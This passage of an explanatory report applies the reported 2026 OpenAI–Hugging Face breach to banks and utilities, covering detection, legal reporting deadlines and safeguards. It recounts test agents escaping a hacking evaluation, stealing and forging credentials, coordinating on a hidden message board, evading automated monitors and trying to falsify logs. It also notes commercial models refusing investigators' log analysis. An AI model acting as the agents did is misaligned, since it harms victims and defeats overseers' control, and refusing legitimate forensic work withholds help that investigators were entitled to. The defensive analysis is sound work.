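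| Length of outage | At $3,000 per MWh | At $10,000 per MWh | At $30,000 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | 24 | 72 |
| 8 hours | 29 | 96 | 288 |
| 24 hours | 86 | 288 | 864 |
| 72 hours | 259 | 864 | 2,592 |

A power company would normally restore its customers in stages. If all 1,200 MW were off for two hours, 600 MW for the next four and 200 MW for the last two, the unserved energy would be 2,400 + 2,400 + 400 = 5,200 MWh. The outage would then cost $52 million instead of $96 million, so manual operation saves a lot of money even if the last customers wait the full eight hours for power.

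At $12 million an hour, the outage would have to last nearly five days to cost as much as the $1.35 billion theft of bank data in the earlier example. This comparison understates the harm of the blackout because the formula leaves out its worst effects.

The formula gives every megawatt-hour the same value, whether it would have run a hospital ventilator or a garden light. It also treats the eighth hour as costing the same as the first, although the harm can jump when a backup runs out. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel and sometimes fail. Mobile phone masts may have batteries for only a few hours, and once they are flat, people cannot call an ambulance. Water companies need electricity for their pumps and treatment works, so a long power cut can become a water shortage. Without phones, it is also harder to tell people that the water is unsafe. Repairs to damaged equipment would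 cost extra.

A similar calculation for water, based on the volume not delivered, would miss even more. If an intruder interfered with the treatment but the pumps kept running, customers would still receive all the water they wanted. The calculated cost would be zero, even if the water made thousands of people ill.

Deaths are the largest omission. People could die from failed medical equipment at home, heat or cold, carbon monoxide from generators run indoors, or accidents at unlit junctions. The number of deaths would depend on the length of the outage, who lost power and the weather, but the $96 million figure would be the same in any weather.

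## Detecting, stopping and reporting the intrusion

The harm an agent could do at a bank or a utility depends partly on how long it takes someone to notice it and shut it out. At Hugging Face, the agents had nearly two days after running their first command on a production worker on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own.

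### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's security tools constantly record activity, nearly all of it harmless. An AI model picks out the records that deserve attention, a job known as triage. Hugging Face says that several of these records, taken together, revealed the intrusion in July.

Hugging Face's triage caught the attack, but late. noze reports that several of the company's tools produced warnings during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem on the attack, explained for SANS that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone on call within minutes on any day.

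The company also had some luck, because many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July and its staff never had to expel the whole group.

### Working out what the agents had done

Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to noze, its staff first gave the logs to leading commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

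The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reconstructing the agents' encryption key. A bank that relied only on the simple search would leave most of the stolen credentials working.

AI analysis can be expensive, and it makes mistakes. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model time in their investigation, paid for by OpenAI, according to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post of their findings. In one error the comment quotes, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model reading the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. A bank's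 investigators would need to check such summaries against the raw logs before telling a regulator what an agent had done.

### Why OpenAI took until 20 July

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Even after the alert of 27 June and the failure of the package store on 4 July, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

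The June and July warnings came from a hacking test, where signs of hacking are normal. OpenAI's incident plan had no specific procedure for misbehaving models, and the company began adding one only afterwards. It had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on the models that help its staff write code, not on research tests.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual login activity around the package store. This alert finally led it to stop the test, which responders began doing at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to hide its activity from defenders, although OpenAI does not report that the agents tried. OpenAI found that the agents'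 attempts to falsify their records had not changed the logs its monitors relied on.

Even then, OpenAI had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. It made the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also come across the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where the agents kept their files. If Hugging Face already knew that name on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch as a worried customer, mentioning it might have let OpenAI make the connection three days earlier.

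OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and the responders in June did not stop it.

### The same steps at a bank or a utility

No public account describes a bank or a utility going through these steps against a straying agent, so the last two columns are supposition.

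| Step | Hugging Face in July | A large bank | A utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | AI triage linked separate alerts | Security alerts, fraud checks, or accounts that disagree with another bank's | Security alerts, or equipment behaving oddly |
| Identify | Decoded the logs with its own AI model | The same, plus a check for altered balances | The same, plus a check of each controller |
| Cut off | Disconnected the affected servers | May have to stop payments | May have to stop the supply or run it by hand |
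| Rebuild | Reinstalled machines from clean copies | Reinstall machines, then reconcile the ledger | Reload controllers, often on site |
| Confirm clean | Compared published software with known originals | Compare records with those of other institutions | Compare programs and settings, then watch the equipment run |

A bank regularly compares its books with those of other banks and card networks, so it might notice a false payment that its security tools had missed. This would not reveal an agent that only copied data. At a utility, operators might see a pump switch off at the wrong moment and at first suspect a faulty sensor. In both places, staff who looked at the activity themselves might be more likely than automated checks to notice an intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents put more effort into evading automated checks than into avoiding people, according to The Next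 Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The hardest decision is cutting the agent off. Hugging Face could disconnect servers and keep its website running, but a bank that disconnects its ledger stops its payments, and other banks may run short of money the same day. The bank's managers would want to be sure before they did that, but the agent would have more time to act while they checked.

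A bank might have a milder option, which is to block the intruder's connections but keep its own links to the payment network open. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers and controlled Hugging Face's machines from outside, through small programs that kept fetching new instructions. Blocking those connections could leave such programs without instructions, but it would not stop the agents themselves, which only their developer could do. The July agents kept running for another six days after Hugging Face locked them out.

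Cancelling stolen credentials may not be enough either. At Hugging Face, the agents took a signing key, the secret a system uses to mark its login tokens as genuine, and used it to make valid tokens. To stop this, defenders have to replace the key, which also cancels the tokens of every legitimate program that relies on it. At a bank, some of those programs would probably handle payments.

Disconnecting the control network from the offices would not help a utility if the agent had already changed a controller's program, because the controller would keep running the altered version. Engineers would have to stop the controller and, where possible, operate the equipment by hand.

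Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Lee, because its staff could not distinguish the test code the agents had scattered from real hidden malware. A bank could rebuild its servers this way but not its ledger, because yesterday's copy would lack today's payments. A utility could reload a pump controller's program if it had kept an up-to-date copy, though someone might have to drive to the site and test it on the pump. Neither could assume that one rebuild would be enough. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, the agents found another flaw almost as soon as the tests resumed.

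To confirm that its published software was clean, Hugging Face compared digests, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. This works for files that are supposed to stay the same. But bank balances change all day, and operators legitimately adjust a controller's settings, so a changed digest proves little until someone explains the change. Similarly, Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs does not prove that no data was stolen.

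### When the law requires a report

A reporting clock is the time a law or rule allows between recognising an incident and telling the authority. The main ones for banks and utilities in the United States and the EU start at different moments:

| Who reports | Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Federal banking regulators' rule of 2021 | The bank determines that a serious enough incident has occurred | 36 hours |
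| EU banks and other financial firms | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| EU energy and water companies, among others | NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller report |
| Major US power grid operators | Standard CIP-008 of NERC, the grid's reliability body | The operator determines that it must report the incident | 1 hour, or until the end of the next day for an attempt |
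| US critical infrastructure | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), not yet in effect | The organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours, and 24 hours after paying a ransom |

None of these reporting periods starts when the intruder gets in. US regulators first proposed to start the period for banks when a bank had a "good faith belief" that an incident had occurred, but moved the start to the later point when the bank determines that one has, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The change spares regulators some false alarms. It also means that the period does not start while a bank is still working out what happened, which could take a long time if an AI agent has left thousands of confusing traces.

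The theft of customer data might not trigger the 36-hour reporting limit. OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) sets that limit for incidents that disrupt a bank's services, cost it a material amount of revenue or threaten financial stability. Goodwin's *Thirty-Six Hour Breach Notification Rule Puts Banking Organizations on Notice* (2021) explains that the rule does not depend on how much personal information the intruder may have seen. A bank that had 50 million customers' records stolen but kept working normally might therefore have to report first under data protection rules, such as the EU's GDPR or New York's rules for financial companies, which both allow 72 hours.

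FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) separately requires a company that provides services to banks to tell them as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has seriously disrupted those services, or probably will, for four hours or more. An agent that quietly used a supplier to reach its bank customers might not cause a disruption that long, so the supplier might not have to report it under this rule.

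US utilities outside the power grid still have no general rule for reporting cyber incidents. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, missed an October 2025 deadline to complete the detailed regulations. They went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and were still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until they take effect, CISA relies largely on voluntary reports from private companies. A utility may still have to file other reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline.

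### The July timeline against the clocks

Suppose the same intrusion had happened at a bank or utility, with the same timing, and staff had recognised it at the time of the agents' last action. Hugging Face's staff must have recognised theirs a little earlier, since they cut off the network before that action. Suppose also that the organisation decided at once that it had to report the intrusion.

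| Time (UTC) | Event or deadline | Hours after the first command |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command | 0 |
| Saturday, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several clusters | 7 |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy source code | 33 |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last action, and assumed moment of recognition | 46 |
| Monday, 15:14 | NERC deadline | 47 |
| Monday, 18:14 | First DORA deadline | 50 |
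| Tuesday 14 July, 14:14 | NIS2 early warning | 70 |
| Wednesday 15 July, 02:14 | US bank deadline | 82 |
| Thursday 16 July, 14:14 | NIS2 fuller report, and CIRCIA if in effect | 118 |

The time of 22:43 comes from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours in all to gain administrator access. By either account, they had it more than a day before the first report would have been due.

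Starting the reporting clocks when the agents broke in would hardly have helped, because nobody can report an intrusion they haven't noticed. In addition, only the one-hour and four-hour limits would have run out before 22:43 on Saturday. A 36-hour limit would have expired at 04:07 on Monday, about three hours after the agents copied the source code.

Reporting an intrusion mostly protects other organisations. Chris Butera of CISA made much the same point in an official statement quoted by Mascellino: "one organization's detection is another's protection". If an agent had entered a supplier that many banks share, an early report from one bank could lead the others to check their own systems while there was still time.

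But that report would probably not reach the AI developer, because the reporting deadlines require a bank or utility to tell the authorities, not the company running the agent. OpenAI learned of the July breach from Hugging Face's public notice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, as The Next Web notes, but developers can only report incidents they know about.

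### Mistaking a test for an attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to the police. It could not tell whether someone had removed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. Five days later, the public learned that "there was no external adversary", as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* put it.

A bank could easily mistake an autonomous AI for criminals or spies, because investigators associate stolen credentials, encrypted traffic and hidden programs with human intruders. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs that an intruder is an AI, including many actions at once, repeated actions and invented material in the logs. Those signs do not show who started the AI. Identifying the model does not show this either, since a criminal in one country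 can use a model from another. At Hugging Face, the agents targeted files connected with a hacking test, which was a clue to their purpose. Agents that broke into a bank for its computing power might leave no such clue.

Investigators have made mistakes like this before. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers using a Russian internet address had broken a water utility's pump. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of a break-in. A contractor for the utility had logged in while on holiday in Russia, months before the pump failed.

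Neither mistake led to retaliation, and Hugging Face did not blame a country in July. But a government would face much more pressure to name a culprit if millions of people had lost power or could not access their money. Schneier on Security argued that the July attack would have been "an international crisis" if the model had come from a Chinese company.

A bank that thought it was dealing with criminals might keep quiet while it waited for a ransom demand or helped the police trace them. The developer, which could switch the agents off, would then not know about the intrusion. If a government blamed another state, it might impose sanctions or attack the computers that the intrusion seemed to come from. In July, investigators tracing the intrusion would have first reached an application owned by a Modal customer, who was also a victim. Disabling it would have harmed that customer and left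 the agents running on OpenAI's servers. A strike on the accused country's power grid would be far worse, because people there would lose their electricity over an attack their government had not made.

Now that so many companies have reported accidents, investigators could also mistake a government's deliberate intrusion for one. A government caught inside a foreign utility could say that a test had gone wrong. Investigators could check the story by comparing the test's logs with the utility's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their credentials, but only if the developer agreed to share the test's logs.

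## Safeguards for banks

A large bank already has defences that a young software company may lack, partly because the law requires them and partly because people have long tried to steal from banks. Most of these defences would also hinder an AI agent, but some depend on assumptions about how thieves or customers behave, and an agent may behave differently.

### What large banks already have

Unlike ordinary software companies, banks have supervisors who check their security. The Federal Reserve (2025) says it issues rules and guidance, examines banks' security programmes and collects data on incidents. Banks' own fraud monitoring compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and holds back unusual ones. Banks also limit how much a customer can send in a day. For large transfers, one employee usually prepares the payment and another approves it. The EU's resilience law, DORA,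 requires banks to test their recovery plans at least once a year.

Fraud monitoring works best against someone who takes money. If an agent only copied records or used the bank's computing power, there would be no payment to examine. Fraud monitoring also assumes that the customer is human. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reported that, according to two industry leaders, banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. Such checks may mistake a legitimate assistant for a fraudster if it pays bills at three in the morning from a data centre.

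Payment limits reduce losses when a thief can work on only a few accounts at a time, but hundreds of agents could send small payments from thousands of accounts. Two-person approval works when a thief would have to deceive or bribe a second employee. But if agents shared stolen logins, as they did in July, one could prepare a payment and another could approve it. The check is much stronger if the second employee has to touch a physical security key.

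Many recovery tests rehearse the loss of a data centre, where the cause has ended by the time repairs begin. After an autonomous intrusion, the agents may still be running and looking for another way in, as OpenAI's agents were after the company rebuilt its package store.

### Credentials that expire

The July agents spread because the machines they entered held credentials that also worked elsewhere. A bank can prevent this by giving each program a credential that expires within minutes and works from only one machine. That machine stores a secret key in a chip, and software cannot copy the key out. The program signs each request for data with the key, and the database checks both the signature and the credential. If an agent posted the credential on a message board, nobody else could use it.

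The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also advises against permanent credentials. It says a system should never trust users just because they are on the right network, and should check their identity and device as well.

An agent running commands on the machine can still use the machine's credential. The bank therefore has to limit what each machine can access, so that the machine that opens customers' payslips cannot query the customer database. It also has to protect the signing key of the system that issues the credentials, or agents could forge logins as they did in July.

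Short-lived credentials also make a bank more vulnerable to outages. If they last 15 minutes and the system that issues them is down for half an hour, every program that relies on it loses access, including those that send payments.

### Tokenised customer data

Tokenisation replaces a sensitive value with a random code. The main database might hold a code in place of a customer's identity number, while a separate, better-guarded system keeps the list that matches codes to real numbers. An agent could still copy the main database, but nobody could use the codes to borrow money in customers' names.

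The 2019 data theft at Capital One shows how tokenisation differs from encryption. The bank said it had encrypted its data, but the hacker's access also let her decrypt it. It had separately tokenised most Social Security and account numbers, and those stayed protected. This helps explain why such a large theft exposed so few Social Security numbers.

Tokenisation protects balances and payment histories much less, because staff and programs need to read them to serve the customer. The system that holds the list matching tokens to the real data also becomes an obvious target.

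### A cap on how many records one login can read

A call-centre employee might open 20 customer records in an hour and has no reason to open 20,000. A bank can put a gateway in front of the database to count the records read through each employee's or program's login and refuse requests above a cap.

The time needed to copy the whole database is then:

Time = N ÷ (r × k)

N is the number of records, r is the hourly cap for each identity, and k is the number of identities the intruder controls. With 50 million records, a cap of 1,000 an hour and one stolen identity, the time needed is 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years. Doubling the number of identities halves the time. The last column of the table uses the 46 hours that the July agents had inside Hugging Face's production systems.

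| Stolen identities | Time to read 50 million records | Records read in 46 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) | 46,000 |
| 14 | 3,571 hours (5 months) | 644,000 |
| 100 | 500 hours (3 weeks) | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 50 hours (2 days) | 46 million |

The July agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. For 14 identities, the cap would reduce the loss from $1.15 billion to about $15 million, and for one identity, to $1 million. These figures use the $23 per customer assumed in the earlier example of a data theft and exclude penalties.

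The cap on reading records only slows an intruder, so it gives little protection if the bank does not notice the break-in. A single identity could still read about 4.4 million records in half a year.

Agents that could forge logins would not need to steal 1,000 of them, but a second cap, on the total number of records all identities could read, would still slow them down. If the bank set this cap at 200,000 records an hour, copying 50 million would take 250 hours, or more than ten days, however many identities the agents had. Agents reading at full speed would use up the allowance and lock out the bank's own staff, though the bank would easily notice the lockout.

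Some programs have to read everything. One that calculates interest overnight might go through all 50 million accounts in eight hours, or 6.25 million an hour, as many as 6,250 capped identities could read. An agent that took over that program could ignore the rest of the table. The bank could run the program inside the database and release only the results it needs, or allow it to run only at a fixed time from a fixed machine. Database administrators may also be able to bypass the gateway.

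### Decoy records

A decoy is a record of an invented customer that no employee has a reason to open. If someone opens it, the bank gets an alert. The decoy does not stop an intruder from reading records, but it makes the intruder easier to detect.

If the bank hides 5,000 decoys among its 50 million records, or one in 10,000, an agent that reads n records at random has about a 0.9999ⁿ chance of missing them all. An agent using one identity and reading at the cap would have a 10% chance of setting off an alert in the first hour, 50% after about seven hours and 99% after 46. Using more identities would not help agents avoid the decoys, because the chance depends on the total number of records they read. With ten identities, they would reach a 50% chance in 42 minutes.

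Agents that search for particular customers might miss decoy records, and the bank has to exempt programs that read every record. Decoy credentials could work better, since the July agents collected real ones in bulk and tried them. But a decoy's alert has to go straight to a person, or staff may overlook it, as staff at Hugging Face overlooked the early warnings.

Decoys could also mislead an agent that has strayed from a test. If the agent tends to explain away evidence that its target is real, as Anthropic's model did, it might take one fake customer as a sign that the whole bank is fake and that it is free to continue. Nobody has reported this, but the possibility is a good reason to make decoys realistic.

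### Separate approval for changes to balances

Ordinary payments change a bank's balances millions of times a day, so employees cannot approve each change. The bank can instead set its ledger to accept a change only when a separate payment system holds a matching instruction. An agent would then have to break into both systems to create a false balance. A second employee would have to approve any manual correction, using a different device and a physical key.

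The ledger can also be add-only, so a correction is a new entry and the old one stays visible. An agent with full control of the ledger's server might still edit the underlying files. To detect this, the bank can calculate a digest of each day's entries after the day closes and store it elsewhere. This works because a closed day's entries, unlike a current balance, should never change.

### Offline copies of the ledger

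If an agent alters or deletes records anyway, the bank needs a copy the agent could not reach. The bank can write one every night to storage that it then disconnects from the network. In the United States, banks in an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor make such copies in a common format, so that customers could access their money even if their bank's systems stayed down.

An offline copy includes any false balances entered before it was made, so the bank has to keep copies that go back longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. Staff also have to practise restoring from the copies, because a bank that first tries this during an attack may find that a file is missing or that the work takes weeks.

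### Giving customers' agents their own way in

To shut out an agent that logs in with a customer's password, the bank has to block the customer too, or make them change the password.

A registered identity would separate an AI agent's access from the customer's. The company that runs the agent would register with the bank and receive a key. The customer would log in to the bank directly and choose what the agent may do. The bank would then give the agent its own credential, recording the customer, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry date. If the agent misbehaved, the bank could cancel that credential without affecting the customer's login.

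The agent would use this credential on a restricted interface built for programs. The interface might let it read balances and pay the electricity bill, but have no command for changing an address or adding a new payee. British and EU banks already provide something similar, because open-banking rules require them to give licensed firms access to a customer's account if the customer consents.

The bank would also set a daily spending limit for each customer and enforce it on its own systems, where the agent could not change it. With a limit of $200, an agent's mistake could cost a customer at most $200 that day. But if a million customers used the same agent, one fault in it could move $200 million in a day, so the bank would also need a limit for each agent company.

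Neither the July agents nor a criminal's agents would be likely to register. Registration would still help the bank find them, because once legitimate agents had their own means of access, the bank could treat automated activity in a session opened with a customer's password as suspicious.

### The dispute over blocking

Some banks have begun to block or restrict outside agents. In September, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). A bank may have to refund a payment that its customer never authorised, so it has good reason to turn away software it cannot identify.

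But blocking also shuts out tools that customers chose, such as a budgeting assistant or an agent that helps a blind customer pay bills. Banks have a commercial reason to block agents too, because one that compares savings rates might move a customer's deposits to a competitor. A customer whose agent is blocked may switch to one that is better at imitating a person, and the bank would then know less than before about which customers use agents.

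American banks had much the same argument in the 2010s with budgeting apps, which logged in with customers' passwords. Some banks cut the apps off for a time, and many banks later gave them a separate interface.

A bank can more easily justify blocking AI agents if it offers them another way to access accounts. Read-only access is a compromise because an agent can't spend money but can still see the customer's payment history.

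### What supervisors asked for in 2026

British authorities mostly asked banks to do familiar things faster. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, told firms to control access tightly, consider automated defences that could keep pace with an AI attack, and be ready to recover quickly. They also asked firms to think about systems that their makers no longer support. Industry guidance in June suggested that banks may have to fix flaws in days or even hours instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

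In September, the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* reported what firms had learned from using AI to find their own security flaws. Firms said they needed to limit the models' permissions and have a person approve riskier actions. This is sensible, since a bank's own defensive agent may have access that an intruder would have to steal. The FCA also suggested that firms ask their main suppliers how they are preparing. Neither the May statement nor the September review created new rules.

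The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July calling for "immediate and proactive measures". Each bank had to draw up an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The plans were due by 31 October. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* adds that banks should find out which outside software they depend on and get assurances from their technology suppliers.

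DORA also requires the EU's most important financial firms to undergo threat-led testing at least every three years. Testers attack a firm's live systems using the methods of real attackers, and most of the staff do not know that it is a test. This is probably the best available check on whether the safeguards work together, though three years is a long gap given how fast AI models are improving. Using AI agents would make the tests more realistic, but it would also mean releasing agents inside a working bank, and this year's accidental break-ins all began with tests.

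New York's financial regulator issued two letters on 21 May about models that find and exploit flaws faster, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*. On 2 September the Federal Reserve released updated resources to help banks manage the use and risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity. Qasim, who examines banks' technology for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, summed up the message to bankers in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* as a need to match innovation with governance, controls, testing and accountability.

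Two days later the Federal Reserve published a report warning that AI could shorten the time banks have to fix a flaw, and that trouble at a shared supplier could affect many banks. The Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators had so far seen no material effect on the financial sector. According to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026), the report also acknowledged that auditors had rated the Federal Reserve Board's own security programme "not effective".

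Anand and colleagues reported that by October, US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in their cyber defence and whether they could control them. But federal agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance that year, and state attorneys general wanted Congress to address them, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). A bank's general duty to manage its risks still covers agents, but banks get little specific advice about them.

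US politicians and officials also disagree about how strict bank examiners should be. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants bank boards to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, but wants oversight to depend on a bank's size and complexity.

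### Costs, and the position of small banks

The safeguards compete for the same engineers. Firms told the FCA that AI was finding flaws faster than they could repair them. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported that Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them. Someone has to check each possible flaw. The ESRB also noted that the procedures banks must follow before changing a system can delay a defence.

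Supervisors can make urgent repairs a little easier for banks. The ECB offered to consider temporary relief from some regulatory work so that banks could concentrate on these repairs. AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter from a European banking lobby, strongly welcomed the offer. Still, *A Mythos moment?*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, warned that the costs may favour attackers. A bank has to keep looking for every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works.

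Imperfect safeguards can still be worth the money. UK Finance reported the Bank of England's finding that tests did not yet show AI models reliably breaking into well-defended targets. It dates from the summer, and the models have improved since.

Small banks have fewer choices because many rent their ledger and payment software from one of a few suppliers. They cannot add a record cap or short-lived credentials unless the supplier provides them. A small bank can ask for better security in its contract, but it has little bargaining power, and switching suppliers would be slow and expensive. It may also struggle to get help in an emergency. Qasim reports that small banks have complained that larger banks respond slowly to urgent requests for information needed to stop a payment.

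Lighter supervision of small banks, as Bowman proposes, would spare them work they can barely manage, but it would be safer if supervisors examined the banks' suppliers more closely. A single supplier could protect hundreds of banks by introducing a record cap, or expose them all by keeping a permanent administrator password.

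## Safeguards for electricity and water utilities

Utilities can't realistically fix security flaws in much of their equipment within days or hours, as banks are advised to do. A bank can install a fix overnight and restart the server before its branches open, but a water company may have to stop a pump to update its controller, and some pumps run all day. Power stations often save such work for planned shutdowns, which can be a year or more apart.

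Security flaws in utility equipment often have no fix. Controllers can stay in service for decades, longer than some manufacturers support them. Udinmwen (2026) reported that 42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix, and that the equipment has nearly twice as many flaws as federal records show.

Even looking for flaws is risky at a utility, because the test messages that a bank's security team routinely sends to every machine could freeze an old controller. Sabin notes that utilities can't always tolerate the disruption that testing or upgrading might cause.

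Logins also work differently at utilities than at banks. Many controllers carry out any correctly written command that reaches them, whoever sent it, because their makers expected them to be on closed networks. These controllers cannot check the short-lived credentials that would protect a bank's database. A strict login system can also be dangerous in a control room, because an operator with an overflowing tank has no time to call a help desk about a locked account.

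Decoys transfer better to utilities. A fake controller that no operator uses could attract an agent that tries everything it finds, and the agent could break it without causing harm. But a utility can change little inside its real controllers, so most of its protection has to be placed around them.

### Taking controllers off the public internet

A controller connected directly to the internet lets an intruder bypass the utility's office network, and most of the summer's attacks on American water systems began this way. In July, CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems, most commonly through a programmable logic controller (PLC) connected to the mobile phone network by a cellular modem (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). That figure counts targeted systems, not confirmed break-ins (Abdullahi, *Hackers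 Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, 2026). By early August, Willson's *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (2026) put the number of systems attacked at 30 or more.

The targets included utilities of all sizes, some with mature security programmes, according to *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body. The attackers changed passwords and altered controllers' network addresses, so the controllers dropped off the network.

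CISA (2026) urged utilities on 30 July to remove exposed controllers from the internet as soon as possible. A utility can unplug the controller's modem or move it to a private mobile network that only the utility's own computers can reach. Either change would also hide the controller from an AI agent that scans thousands of internet addresses and attacks any that respond.

The measure fails when nobody knows that the modem exists. The modem's address belongs to the phone company, so a routine scan of the utility's own addresses will miss it, as Gartner (2026) describes in *CISA Alert*. Abdullahi adds that equipment installed by a supplier may be missing from the utility's inventory. Outsiders who spot the controller often can't warn the utility, because registrations on consumer and mobile networks often name only the phone or internet company. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026)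 found about 134,000 exposed industrial systems worldwide, roughly 70% of them on these networks.

*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that on 21 August CISA published instructions for organizations to find their own equipment exposed to the internet. In October, *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reported that neither published warnings nor the attacks had done much to reduce the amount of important equipment left online.

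Contractors may be able to fix this fastest. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warned that some contractors had given several customers similar network set-ups, so an attack that worked in one town could work in another. A contractor that corrected its standard set-up could therefore protect every town it serves.

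### Separating the office from the controls

Once the controllers are off the internet, an intruder has to reach them from the office network or a supplier's connection. Segmentation blocks the office route with a firewall that allows only a short list of connections between the office and control networks. Many utilities also put a small buffer network between the two. The control network copies its readings to a server there, and the billing department reads them from that server, so no office computer connects directly to a controller. The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had to cross from the office network to the control network, and so would an agent that had entered through a utility's email.

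Segmentation tends to weaken over the years. Someone opens the firewall for a week's work and forgets to close it, or an engineer plugs the same laptop into both networks. The company that installed a turbine ten years ago may still have its own connection to the turbine that bypasses the firewall. If the same administrator password works on both networks, an agent that steals it on the office side can log in to the other side through a connection that the firewall allows.

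A one-way data link, or data diode, is much harder to get through. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter on the control side and only a receiver on the office side. Readings can leave, but even an attacker with a stolen password or a zero-day can't send a command back, because the office side has no transmitter.

The diode protects only its own cable, however, and an agent could still get in through a forgotten modem. Staff also can't send software updates through the diode, so they may carry them in on a USB stick, which can bring malware, or install an ordinary two-way connection beside it for convenience. And a diode doesn't suit every part of a utility. A control room has to send commands to its remote pumps and substations, so an agent that took over the control room could send commands too.

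### Supervised access for suppliers

Few small utilities could do without the contractor who maintains their pumps from a distance. They can let the contractor in under supervision instead:

1. The contractor asks for access to a particular controller at a particular time.
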